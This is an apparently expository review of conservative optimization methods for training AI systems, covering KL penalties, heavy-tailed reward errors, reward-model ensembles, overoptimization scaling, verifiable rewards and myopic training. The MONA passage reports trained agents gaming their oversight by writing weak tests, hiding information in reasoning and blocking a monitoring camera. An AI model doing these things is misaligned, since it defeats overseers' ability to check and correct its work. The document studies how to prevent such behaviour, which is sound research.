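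The set of hypotheses must be large if it is to keep the true one. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of one in a million, a 99 percent guarantee means admitting hypotheses with weights as low as roughly one hundred-millionth of the total. With more hypotheses there is more disagreement, so the system has to ask more often. An earlier theorem by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda limits how often it asks by showing that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. That limit allows a probability of 1/√t at step t. Such a system would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps and two million times in its first trillion, so it would need people on hand indefinitely, even though each request became less likely.

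Nobody knows how to compute this imitator or a good approximation of it. An ensemble of models might stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse using one where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers every relevant hypothesis.

The method also sacrifices some capability. The paper claims a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" but acknowledges that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves. One LessWrong commenter on Cohen and colleagues objected more bluntly that the plan works until someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another answered that if past rewards extrapolate to a new situation, normal behaviour probably does too. A third disagreed, because a person can reasonably reward a chess win or a cure for malaria even when they might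 not take the steps that led to it. The third commenter has the stronger argument about recognizing success. But a reward for curing malaria does not by itself distinguish acceptable strange steps from dangerous ones, which the base policy was supposed to do.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty can also fail when the base policy is the one people trust. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and examines how likely very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Wealth and financial returns are familiar examples.

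Suppose a proxy reward has a heavy tail, exceeding x with probability 1/x³. An optimizer could leave almost all its behaviour unchanged and produce answers that score above some threshold t slightly more often, so that they make up 10/t of all its answers. For comparison, the last column gives the penalty if the proxy reward had an exponential tail, exceeding x with probability e^−x. In every row, the average proxy reward rises by at least 10.

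| Threshold t | Share of answers above t | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the penalty shrinks towards zero as the optimizer seeks rarer and more extreme scores. If those scores come from errors, the system earns a large proxy reward by changing one answer in 100,000 but achieves nothing of value. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

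"Catastrophic" here means that the true reward is no better than the base policy's. When the true reward has light tails, a tiny KL divergence also keeps its average from falling far. That protection would disappear if a single bad answer could do almost unlimited harm, because one such answer in 100,000 would then be enough to pull the average far down.

The penalty can work when the tails are light. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. In this case a stronger optimizer does better, as in Gao and colleagues' simple noise model.

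Independence is a demanding condition, because errors can average zero at every level of quality and still depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward follows a standard normal distribution and only mediocre answers have errors, which are normally distributed with mean zero. The errors vary more than quality does, so an extreme score is more likely to come from an overrated mediocre answer than from an excellent one, and selecting harder for high scores drives the average true reward back to zero. The overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured suggests that real errors do depend on quality.

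Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models are heavy-tailed by using two open ones to score 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one model's results on random sequences were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring sequences found none worth exploiting. Using the best of them 1 percent of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence from the original model and raise the average score by only about 0.02. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and later sources of reward may behave differently. A trading system rewarded with its profits would naturally have a heavy-tailed reward, and capping that reward would teach it to ignore enormous losses.

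*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalize large increases in an answer's probability more severely. The paper proves that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence limits how far the average proxy reward can rise for a broad class of heavy tails. To test the proposal, Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model on a reward model's scores after raising their size to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which keeps the ranking but stretches the extremes. Under a KL penalty, the rating from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, whereas under the Rényi penalties it usually rose and levelled off. They stress that they made the tails heavy on purpose, so the result shows which penalty works with such rewards but gives little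 evidence of how common those rewards are.

The measure at the extreme end of the Rényi family depends only on the largest factor by which any answer's probability has risen, which is the factor a quantilizer limits. Exploiting the heavy tail in the table's last row would incur a large penalty under this measure, because the optimizer multiplies the probability of extreme scores by ten trillion. But in Cohen and colleagues' proof, the twins guarantee that no sequence of actions becomes more than 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely if the four terms sum to 100 bits. Their result therefore applies to the stricter measures too, and changing the penalty does not remove the need for a better imitator.

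### Whether developers still use the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty for departing from a purely predictive base policy. That is now doubtful. Training on human preferences still typically includes the penalty, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Practice varies more for reasoning models, which mostly learn from verifiable rewards, given for outcomes that can be checked, such as a correct final answer. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that some of these methods drop the penalty to allow larger changes, while other researchers find that a well-designed penalty improves both reasoning and stability.

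The reasons for dropping the KL penalty vary. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets it to zero because it would discourage behaviour that the base model rarely produces, which is a specific case of the ceiling argument. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) leaves it out because the policy and a reference model would not both fit in the memory of two GPUs. *iGRPO* (2026), another method for training reasoning models, keeps it.

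Small-scale comparisons suggest the penalty has a modest effect on reasoning scores. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing it from a standard method raised a small model's average accuracy on mathematics tests from 53.4 to 54.0 percent. *APO* (2025) found that a model for images and text learned faster without the penalty, but later began to reason worse and scored lower on general tests.

Some developers keep a KL penalty but change the reference model during training. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) periodically replaces the reference model with a newer one, and *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalizes divergence from the version of the policy that generated the latest data. In the second paper's experiments, removing the penalty made the standard method collapse when rewards were rare. These penalties stabilize training, but they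 limit only the size of each step. After a hundred steps, the system may be very far from anything people originally trusted, so even the weakened guarantee no longer applies.

The question remains open for the leading commercial models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a Chinese developer's technical report, describes a standard recipe of supervised training, reinforcement learning and distillation, which could be used with or without a KL penalty.

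Training without a KL penalty can still be cautious if the reward itself is cautious. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained policies with and without KL regularization. The policy did much better with regularization when the reward model was ordinary, but better without it when the reward model had been tuned to be pessimistic. This suggests that the KL penalty had partly been compensating for an overconfident reward.

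## What caution costs and gains in experiments

To measure the downside of caution, researchers need to know the true reward of thousands of outputs, and human ratings on that scale are expensive. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters. They treated its score as the true reward, so they could track how it changed as they optimized a system on smaller, less accurate reward models. Several later experiments use the same design.

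### How the true reward rises and falls

The stand-in judge had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher, and reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from most of those labels. Gao and colleagues then optimized a language model on each reward model, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning. The judge's score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the results:

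best-of-n sampling: true reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Both α and β are fitted numbers. Here β measures how strongly overoptimization lowers the true reward, and it is unrelated to the weight of a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

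With best-of-n, the true reward peaks at α²/4β, when d, the square root of the KL divergence, is α/2β. Doubling d from there, which quadruples the KL divergence, erases the whole gain. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and halving β with α fixed doubles the peak reward.

Caution that stops a system before its true reward peaks loses the gain still to come, but stopping at the peak loses nothing. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not raise the peak. At any given KL divergence, a penalized run had the same true reward as an unpenalized run that had reached the same divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

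Gao and colleagues also checked whether a more capable system overoptimizes sooner. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher level. But true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly the same. This is mildly good news for conservative methods, though it rests on only two model sizes. Neither model could deliberately manipulate its reward model, and the researchers say their formulas may not hold for systems that can.

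Removing the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimization. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model directly on human comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also describes how often GPT-4 prefers the answers of models trained this way. Correcting for answer length did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

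### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of human feedback. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one. They had a judge model with 70 billion parameters compare 300 pairs of answers for each of up to 1,000 prompts. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, then measured the highest true reward that best-of-n sampling reached on 128 new prompts.

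That peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With clean labels, this formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. For the smallest reward model, it explained 99.2 percent and a plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent, so the experiment is stronger evidence for very slow growth than for this exact curve.

Their theory gives an upper limit. If M is the number of comparisons, K the allowed KL divergence in nats, σ the standard deviation of true quality among answers, and p the share of all answers that suit a given prompt, then

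gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

In the most generous case, where p is 1, the limit is about 5.2σ for 300,000 comparisons and 6.4σ for 300 million, so a thousand times as much data raises it by 23 percent. The formula also suggests that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the data, to about 13 nats for 300,000 comparisons and 20 for 300 million. A smaller budget gives up some of the gain the data could support, and a larger one adds only the risk of overoptimization.

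This seems to be a mathematical version of the ceiling argument, and it depends on a strong assumption. In the model, the true rewards of different answers are independent, so comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third. A reward that can't extrapolate will limit a system to answers that someone has compared. Real reward models do extrapolate, and the ones in the experiment were useful on prompts outside their training data. Even so, the measured growth was slow enough that it should worry an optimist.

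### Ensembles of reward models

Ensembles were the first remedy to be tested systematically. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: the average, the average minus a multiple of the variance, and the lowest score. The model they used as a judge had 7 billion parameters. In some runs they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, because human raters disagree at least that often.

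In the main best-of-n experiment, with up to 12,500 samples, neither cautious rule overoptimized, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy. All three finished up to about 30 percent above the average single reward model with clean labels, and about 75 percent above it with noisy ones (70 in the paper's abstract). These figures compare results at the end of the search. A single reward model that had passed its peak by then would have done better with fewer samples, so someone who knew when to stop could have achieved part of the gain with a single model.

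The reinforcement learning runs show more clearly that the kind of caution matters. On its own, a KL penalty prevented overoptimization only at a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. When the penalty was combined with either cautious ensemble rule, a weight of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss in performance. The KL penalty penalizes every departure from the base policy, including good ones, while the ensemble penalizes only those on which its members disagree. With noisy labels, this disagreement grew about two and a half times during training on the average score, but only by about 20 percent when the score included a variance penalty.

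Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results. They trained on real human comparisons and used a larger reward model as the judge. When their best ensemble, which used the plain average, chose among summaries, its choices beat the starting model's summaries 90 percent of the time, compared with 85.3 percent for a single reward model. The average usually matched or beat every cautious rule, and the minimum was generally worse. In these tests, most of the benefit came from averaging out the errors of individual models, and pessimism added little.

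Hahami and colleagues suggest why pessimism can disappoint. Taking the minimum score discards all the others. With five models, the variance rule's penalty is partly noise, because the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71 percent even when the scores follow a normal distribution.

A larger ensemble would reduce that noise but would not correct mistakes that all the members share. Eisenstein and colleagues found five such mistakes after reinforcement learning:

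- The helpful assistant wrote about half its answers as lists, against 8 percent in the human data.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length.
- The same summaries copied passages twice as long from the original.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- They also left out numbers, which are easy to get wrong.

The ensemble members all rewarded these habits, so penalizing disagreement did not discourage them. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases but can agree, wrongly, about outputs far from their training data, because they all extrapolate in the same way. Disagreement may therefore fail to show where the reward estimates stop being reliable, including for the plans in the ceiling argument, which are very far from anything people have judged.

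Later work has mostly tried to reduce the compute that ensembles need or to make their members more varied. According to a survey in *UMM-RM* (2025), some researchers give one shared network several small output layers, and others train small add-on modules, which resist overoptimization better. Another method averages the parameters of several reward models into a single model, which takes little compute to run but leaves no disagreement to measure. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues that even ensembles of add-on modules need extra memory and compute, and looks for a measure of uncertainty that works with one existing reward model.

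### One formula behind the ensemble rules

The formula that Hahami and colleagues derive with an imaginary adversary, −τ log E[exp(−r/τ)], covers all three ensemble rules. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it reduces to the variance rule in three steps:

1. The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/τ) and rescales. The result is another normal distribution with the same variance, but with its mean lowered by σ²/τ.
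2. The adversary pays τ times the KL divergence between the two distributions. For normal distributions of equal variance, that divergence is the squared shift divided by 2σ², so the price comes to σ²/(2τ).
3. The adversary wants the lowest total of reward plus price, which is μ − σ²/τ + σ²/(2τ) = μ − σ²/(2τ).

This is why plans B and C tie at τ = 4. The adversary lowers C's mean of 10 by 6.25 but incurs a penalty of 3.125, which is added back to give a score of 6.875. B's score is also 6.875, only 0.125 below its mean of 7.

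Hahami and colleagues set τ equal to β, the weight of the KL penalty, which gives the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance. Developers would then not have to tune the variance penalty, but the resulting weight can be far from those that worked. Coste and colleagues combined ensembles with a KL weight of 0.01, for which the formula gives a variance weight of 50, but they used 0.1 in the training runs where they tracked disagreement. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two weights serve different purposes and need not be equal, and they ran no experiments.

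The mathematics doesn't favour caution by itself, either. In the same paper, a Bayesian argument without an adversary leads to the mean *plus* the variance divided by 2β, a rule that favours uncertain plans. The rule becomes pessimistic only if we choose to guard against the worst case.

### Best-of-n with a penalty for strangeness

Yu and colleagues needed only one reward model because they measured uncertainty by how badly a small second network reproduced that model's internal features. They call the resulting penalty "caution" because it is the reverse of the curiosity bonus that some learning agents receive for exploring unfamiliar situations. Training the second network requires prompts but no human ratings.

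The test used a language model with 3 billion parameters and drew up to 512 answers to each question. The second network was trained only on answers to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard covers reasoning outside mathematics. Each table cell gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of samples, then at 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Familiarity alone | Both combined |
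|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On all three tests, adding the penalty raised both peak and final accuracy. The higher peak can't be explained by stopping the search at a better moment, as a higher final accuracy could be. On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points at the peak and 9.6 points at 512 samples. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy with the penalty as rising steadily with more samples, but their figures show a drop of 1.5 points after the peak.

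The middle column matters most for the question of scaling. A rule that ignored the reward model and picked the most familiar answer did nearly as well as the combination on GSM8K and better on the other two tests. The cautious system therefore succeeded mainly by giving typical answers. The chess models that beat their teachers when sampled at a low temperature gained in much the same way. Both approaches have the same limitation, because a rule that prefers typical answers will pass over a brilliant one that the model produces once in 500 tries.

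In one of the paper's examples, the penalty for unfamiliar answers evidently detected an unusual form that happened to accompany a mistake. In a word problem about laundry, Raymond does half as much as Sarah, but a long, orderly answer used half of David's amount instead. The reward model ranked this wrong answer at or near the top of 1,000. With the penalty it fell to 996th, probably because it also ignored the required format for the final number. On another problem, a short correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. The penalty would presumably also have lowered the rank of a correct answer in an unusual form.

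Caution reduced peak accuracy when the measure of uncertainty was poor. Yu and colleagues also tested a version whose second network learned to copy random features instead of the reward model's. With an 80 percent weight on uncertainty, this version raised accuracy at 512 samples from 71.2 to 74.9 percent but lowered peak accuracy from 78.9 to 78.1 percent. With the reward model's features, the same weight raised accuracy at 512 samples to 81.0 percent and peak accuracy to 82.1 percent. The networks that copied the features most accurately gave lower peaks because they could also copy the features of strange answers.

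Yu and colleagues prove that their penalty beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified setting, and that its shortfall from the best available answer becomes negligible, in relative terms, as the number of samples grows. In this setting, a few features determine an answer's true quality, and the reward model scores all of them correctly. Its errors come entirely from other features, which have no effect on quality. Under that assumption, ignoring the unfamiliar can't sacrifice any quality. The assumption rules out the ceiling argument's third premise, that the best plans are unlike anything people have judged, so the theorem can't be used against that premise.

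### Limiting the whole distribution of answers

The pessimistic method in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, by Huang and colleagues, is theoretically optimal in the worst case. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the method limits how far the distribution of chosen answers may move from the base policy, rather than scoring answers one at a time. It measures this distance by the χ² divergence, which averages the squared ratio of new to old probabilities, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio.

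The χ² divergence squares the ratio of new to old probability, so it rises steeply when a rare answer becomes more likely. Raising an answer's probability from one in ten to one in two gives a KL divergence of 0.51 nats and a χ² divergence of 1.8. Raising it from one in 10,000 to one in two gives a KL divergence of 3.9 nats, about eight times as much, and a χ² divergence of about 2,500. A system with a limit on χ² divergence will hardly ever choose answers that the base policy almost never gives, however high their reward.

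Yu and colleagues report that accuracy under this method does not fall as the number of samples grows, but that the method struggles to beat ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen number of samples. They attribute this to the method treating all unusual answers as equally suspect, regardless of how likely the reward model is to misjudge them. Adam Block is an author of both papers, so the criticism does not come only from a competing group. It also fits the theory, since a method designed for the worst possible reward model will lose some performance when the actual one is better.

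### Approval one step at a time

Caution can also limit how far ahead a system plans. In *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, Farquhar and colleagues train an agent to maximize only the immediate reward for each step. An overseer may approve of a step because it looks useful for later, but the agent gains nothing from the step's actual effect on later rewards, so it has no incentive to set up a trick that pays off later. Kosoy's proposal for quantilizing over short periods uses a similar idea.

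Farquhar and colleagues tested short-sighted training in three settings. In one, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, so it can make its own work easier by writing weak tests. In another, a language model handling loan applications can hide information about the applicant in its reasoning. The third is a simple grid world in which an agent can block the camera that monitors it. Systems trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned these tricks. Short-sighted training prevented them, even though the overseer could not detect them.

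The drawback of this method is that the agent can't learn the value of a step from how things turn out. If the overseer doesn't see why an early step is useful, the agent has no reason to take it. For example, if an overseer had thought AlphaGo's move 37 was bad, winning the game would not have corrected that judgment. The overseer's foresight directly limits the agent, whereas a penalty on uncertainty can shrink as evidence comes in.

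### Who judged the results

An experiment can test caution on superhuman work only if the system produces something that the people or models that supply its reward could not judge. Every published comparison relied on either a judge larger than the reward models under test or an answer key.

| Experiment | Learned rewards under test | Judge of true performance |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 3 million to 3 billion parameters | Reward model with 6 billion parameters |
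| Coste and colleagues | Five models, 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters each | Reward model with 7 billion parameters |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Five models, 220 million to 3 billion parameters each | A larger reward model and Google's PaLM 2 |
| Yu and colleagues | One open reward model | Answer keys |
| Aouad and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion parameters | Reward model with 70 billion parameters |

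When the reward model that supplied the labels is also the judge, its score is the true reward by definition, so it can't be systematically wrong, even if the labels are noisy. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, since appearances can fool real raters. Results from Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that a judge trained on the same human data as the ensembles can miss overoptimization. PaLM 2, which had not learned from that data, detected more overoptimization in the same systems than their larger reward model, which had.

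*MONA* comes closer to the superhuman case in one respect, because its overseers could not see the tricks. But the researchers could see them, and the tasks were easy for people to judge.

The results on BIG-Bench Hard are the closest to a test on tasks the reward model can't judge. When the reward model chose the highest-scoring of 512 answers, only 1.7 percent were correct, while choosing by familiarity alone kept accuracy at 22.1 percent. A single random answer would have been correct at most about 17 percent of the time, because that was the reward model's best accuracy across sample sizes that included one. So when the reward model failed, caution prevented the collapse and modestly improved on random choice by falling back on what the language model usually says.

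These experiments support caution where the reward is reliable and show that it can fail gracefully just outside that region. None of them showed a cautious system finding excellent answers that its reward could not recognize, or gave one a chance to produce work that people could not check, so the superhuman case remains untested. A direct test would train the reward on judges who often get the task wrong, then use a separate, accurate check to see whether the cautious system outperforms the judges or only matches them.

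## Whether reliable rewards can be extended beyond unaided human judgment

Once people have examined plan C and reduced its uncertainty from 5 to 1, a cautious system will choose it if its estimated reward stays at 10. If the estimate falls to 3, C scores 2 at λ = 1, which is lower than even A's score. The system chooses sensibly in both cases while remaining just as cautious.

After the check, B and C have the same uncertainty, so the penalty no longer affects the choice between them. The system picks C whenever C's new estimate is above 7. If the original figures were well calibrated and C's possible values follow a bell curve, the chance of this is about 73 percent. The real chance is probably lower, because a search for high estimates tends to find overrated plans.

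Much of the disagreement about conservative optimization therefore depends on whether checking can keep up with the system's search. If the reliable region keeps growing, a pessimistic system can choose plans from the newly added part. Methods that keep a system near a base policy benefit less. For example, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 will pick plan C at most 10 percent of the time, however thoroughly people check it, unless designers retrain the base policy on the checked plans.

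### Where an automatic reward gets its evidence

One way to extend reliable rewards beyond unaided human judgment is to replace human opinion with an automatic check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the available rewards and sorts them by the evidence each score is based on.

| Evidence behind the score | Example | How it goes wrong |
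|---|---|---|
| Human judgments that a learned judge reapplies | A language model grades essays against a list of criteria | The judge favours long answers or its own style |
| The system's own confidence or agreement | Training rewards the most common of 16 answers | A popular mistake earns the reward |
| A stored reference answer | Training rewards reasoning that makes the known answer more probable | Other valid answers score badly |
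| An outcome in an environment | A program passes its tests, a player wins, or a proof checker accepts a proof | The tests or rules leave something out |

None of these needs a person to read every answer, but that doesn't make them reliable. The clearest case is majority voting. If 10 of 16 samples contain the same wrong answer, those 10 earn a reward of 1, the other 6 earn 0, and training makes the mistake more common. According to Yang and colleagues, prolonged training of this kind can make the reward stop tracking accuracy and lead to template answers. A pessimistic system that treated such agreement as certainty would fail in the same way as the ensembles whose members shared a mistake.

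Outcomes in an environment are stronger evidence because they do not come from the system's own beliefs. AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games because the rules of Go determine the winner.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

Formal mathematics comes closest to a reward that stays correct where human judgment fails. In a proof assistant such as Lean, someone writes a theorem in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proposed proof follows from the rules. People need to understand the theorem, but they don't need to follow the proof. A pessimistic system would have no reason to avoid a valid proof, even if it looked strange or had a million steps that nobody would read.

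Yang and colleagues describe several systems that learn from this signal. DeepSeek Prover V2 breaks a difficult theorem into smaller goals and earns reward when Lean accepts the result. Seed Prover writes complete proofs and revises them using Lean's feedback.

The kernel does not check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. If someone accidentally includes a condition that no number satisfies, the theorem is trivially true and a very short proof will pass. A system that searches hard for accepted proofs will benefit from every such mistake. A sound proof that takes too long to check may also earn no more than a bad one, even though a timeout doesn't show that the proof is wrong.

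Proofs in ordinary language have weaker support. DeepSeekMath V2 trains on the verdicts of a language model that assesses whether a proof is correct, complete and rigorous. That model has learned to apply human standards, so an extensive search for proofs it approves may find some that only look rigorous. A proof approved by a language model should therefore be treated as much less certain than one accepted by Lean, even if the same system produced both. A result with neither kind of support remains unconfirmed until mathematicians have worked through it.

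Formal checking also covers only what has been formally described. A proof checker can confirm that a bridge design satisfies a set of equations, but not that the equations describe the wind accurately.

### Checks that catch only some failures

Most automatic checks cover only part of what matters. A program that passes three example tests may fail on a fourth input. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) calls such checks one-sided, because failing one is strong evidence that an answer is wrong, but passing means only that the check found no fault. The paper compares five checks with the correct verdicts, using answers from a language model with 4 billion parameters.

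| Benchmark | Check | Share of wrong answers caught | Share of passing answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (programming) | Public example tests | 87.9% | 64.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Public example tests | 89.2% | 24.0% |
| CodeContests (programming) | Public example tests | 91.3% | 20.7% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Rules about format and allowed values | 34.8% | 73.0% |
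| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model searches its own answer for errors | 12.5% | 46.3% |

The tests for TACO and LiveCodeBench caught almost the same share of wrong answers, but an answer that passed was much less likely to be correct on TACO because its problems were harder. The figures imply that about 94 percent of all TACO answers were wrong, compared with 75 percent on LiveCodeBench.

The same arithmetic applies less favorably to very ambitious plans, most of which will presumably be bad. If only one plan in 1,000 is good, a check that catches 99 percent of the bad ones still passes about ten bad plans for each good one. So a check that works well on ordinary tasks can become nearly useless on harder ones, even if it catches the same share of bad plans.

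Ordinary training rewards every answer that passes, which strengthens any shortcut the check misses. Xu and colleagues propose a more cautious method that never rewards a pass and only makes failed answers less likely. How strongly it does this depends on how many answers to the same problem passed. If 4 out of 16 pass, the method gives each failure a weight of one quarter, and if none pass, it changes nothing. The correction also weakens once a failed answer is less likely than it was in the original model.

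The cautious method raised the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts from 46.9 to 52.9 percent, averaged across the five benchmarks. GRPO, a standard method that favours answers scoring above their group's average, reached 48.9 percent with the same checks. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the cautious method raised the share from 44.9 to 52.1 percent and GRPO raised it to 48.3 percent, although GRPO did slightly better on the mathematics problems.

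Caution improved performance here because it discarded the unreliable part of the reward. But the model learns nothing from problems on which every attempt fails, and those are the problems just beyond its current ability.

### Whether checkable rewards add new abilities

Even a perfect check is useful only if the system sometimes produces good outputs. Researchers disagree about whether training on verifiable rewards lets a language model solve new problems or mainly makes it more consistent on problems it could already solve.

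Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2 percent of the time. Training raises its success rate to 90 percent on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. On a single attempt, the trained model averages 45 percent and the base model 2 percent. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model has a 99 percent chance of solving each one at least once, while the trained model can still solve only one of them.

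Yue and colleagues found this reversal in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points when each had 128 attempts at each problem. The researchers also read the base model's correct answers to competition problems it rarely solved. They found sound reasoning for five of the six problems they could clearly assess, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked answers, did add new reasoning patterns.

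If this account is right, staying near the base policy sacrifices little capability. If the base model gives an answer once in 256 attempts, making it give that answer every time takes about 5.5 nats of KL divergence. A quantilizer with q at 1/256 and a perfect check would achieve the same. But on this account, even a perfect check would not take the system beyond what its base model can occasionally do, and that model learned mostly from people.

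*ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the opposing evidence. According to Yang and colleagues, it found that prolonged training kept expanding the range of problems a model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and some tasks unlike those in its earlier training, but that progress levelled off on others.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer a way to reconcile the two findings. They first trained a network to recognize images from classes that ranged from common to rare, then continued with reinforcement learning. Concentrating on the rare classes widened the range of images the network could recognize, but with further training it forgot the common classes and the range shrank. Their experiments with language models suggest the same trade-off, in which hard problems extend a model's abilities the most, but forgetting easier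 problems can hide the gain in a field where the base model was already good.

The gain may also depend on only a few token choices. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let a base model write solutions to 120 competition problems and substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4 percent of the tokens and raised accuracy from 10.0 to 18.4 percent, close to the trained model's 19.3 percent. Making the base model favour its own most likely solutions brought no consistent gain on these problems. With 256 attempts, the base model with substituted tokens solved 67.5 percent of the problems, and the trained model solved 61.4 percent. Much of the improvement therefore came without the loss of variety that training usually causes.

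That variety matters for rare, excellent plans. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) concludes that training helps a model when its most common answer is correct and harms it when it gives the correct answer only rarely, which is the case the ceiling argument is about.

### Getting past a wall of failures

GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so a group in which every answer fails provides no training signal. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 625 groups of 16 will include a success.

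Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, supplemented reinforcement learning with a teacher's worked solutions. In each of three rounds, they found problems near or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on the teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models, the average share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain is impressive for so few examples, but the teacher had to know how to solve those problems, so work beyond every available teacher would need another source of help.

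A new ability could come from the system's own mastery of smaller steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training makes a model more reliable at steps it can already solve, and so produces complete solutions that the base model lacked. Suppose a problem takes 40 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a trillion attempts. If training raises each step to 95 percent, the model will solve the problem 13 percent of the time, which is in practice a new ability even though none of the steps is new.

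Experiments give this idea partial support. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a task in which a model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle more numbers than it had trained on and expressions with unfamiliar structures, though some structures remained difficult. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning helped a model link three to five problems in a chain, but only if its earlier training included chains of two. Knowing the separate skills was not enough, which conflicts with earlier research.

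Building long solutions this way can move a system far from a base policy it must stay near. Raising the probability of one step from 50 to 95 percent adds about 0.5 nats of KL divergence, so doing this for 40 steps adds about 20. The artificial teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment learned to fall silent within that limit. A penalty on uncertainty suits this case better, since it can stay low if a reliable check covers every step.

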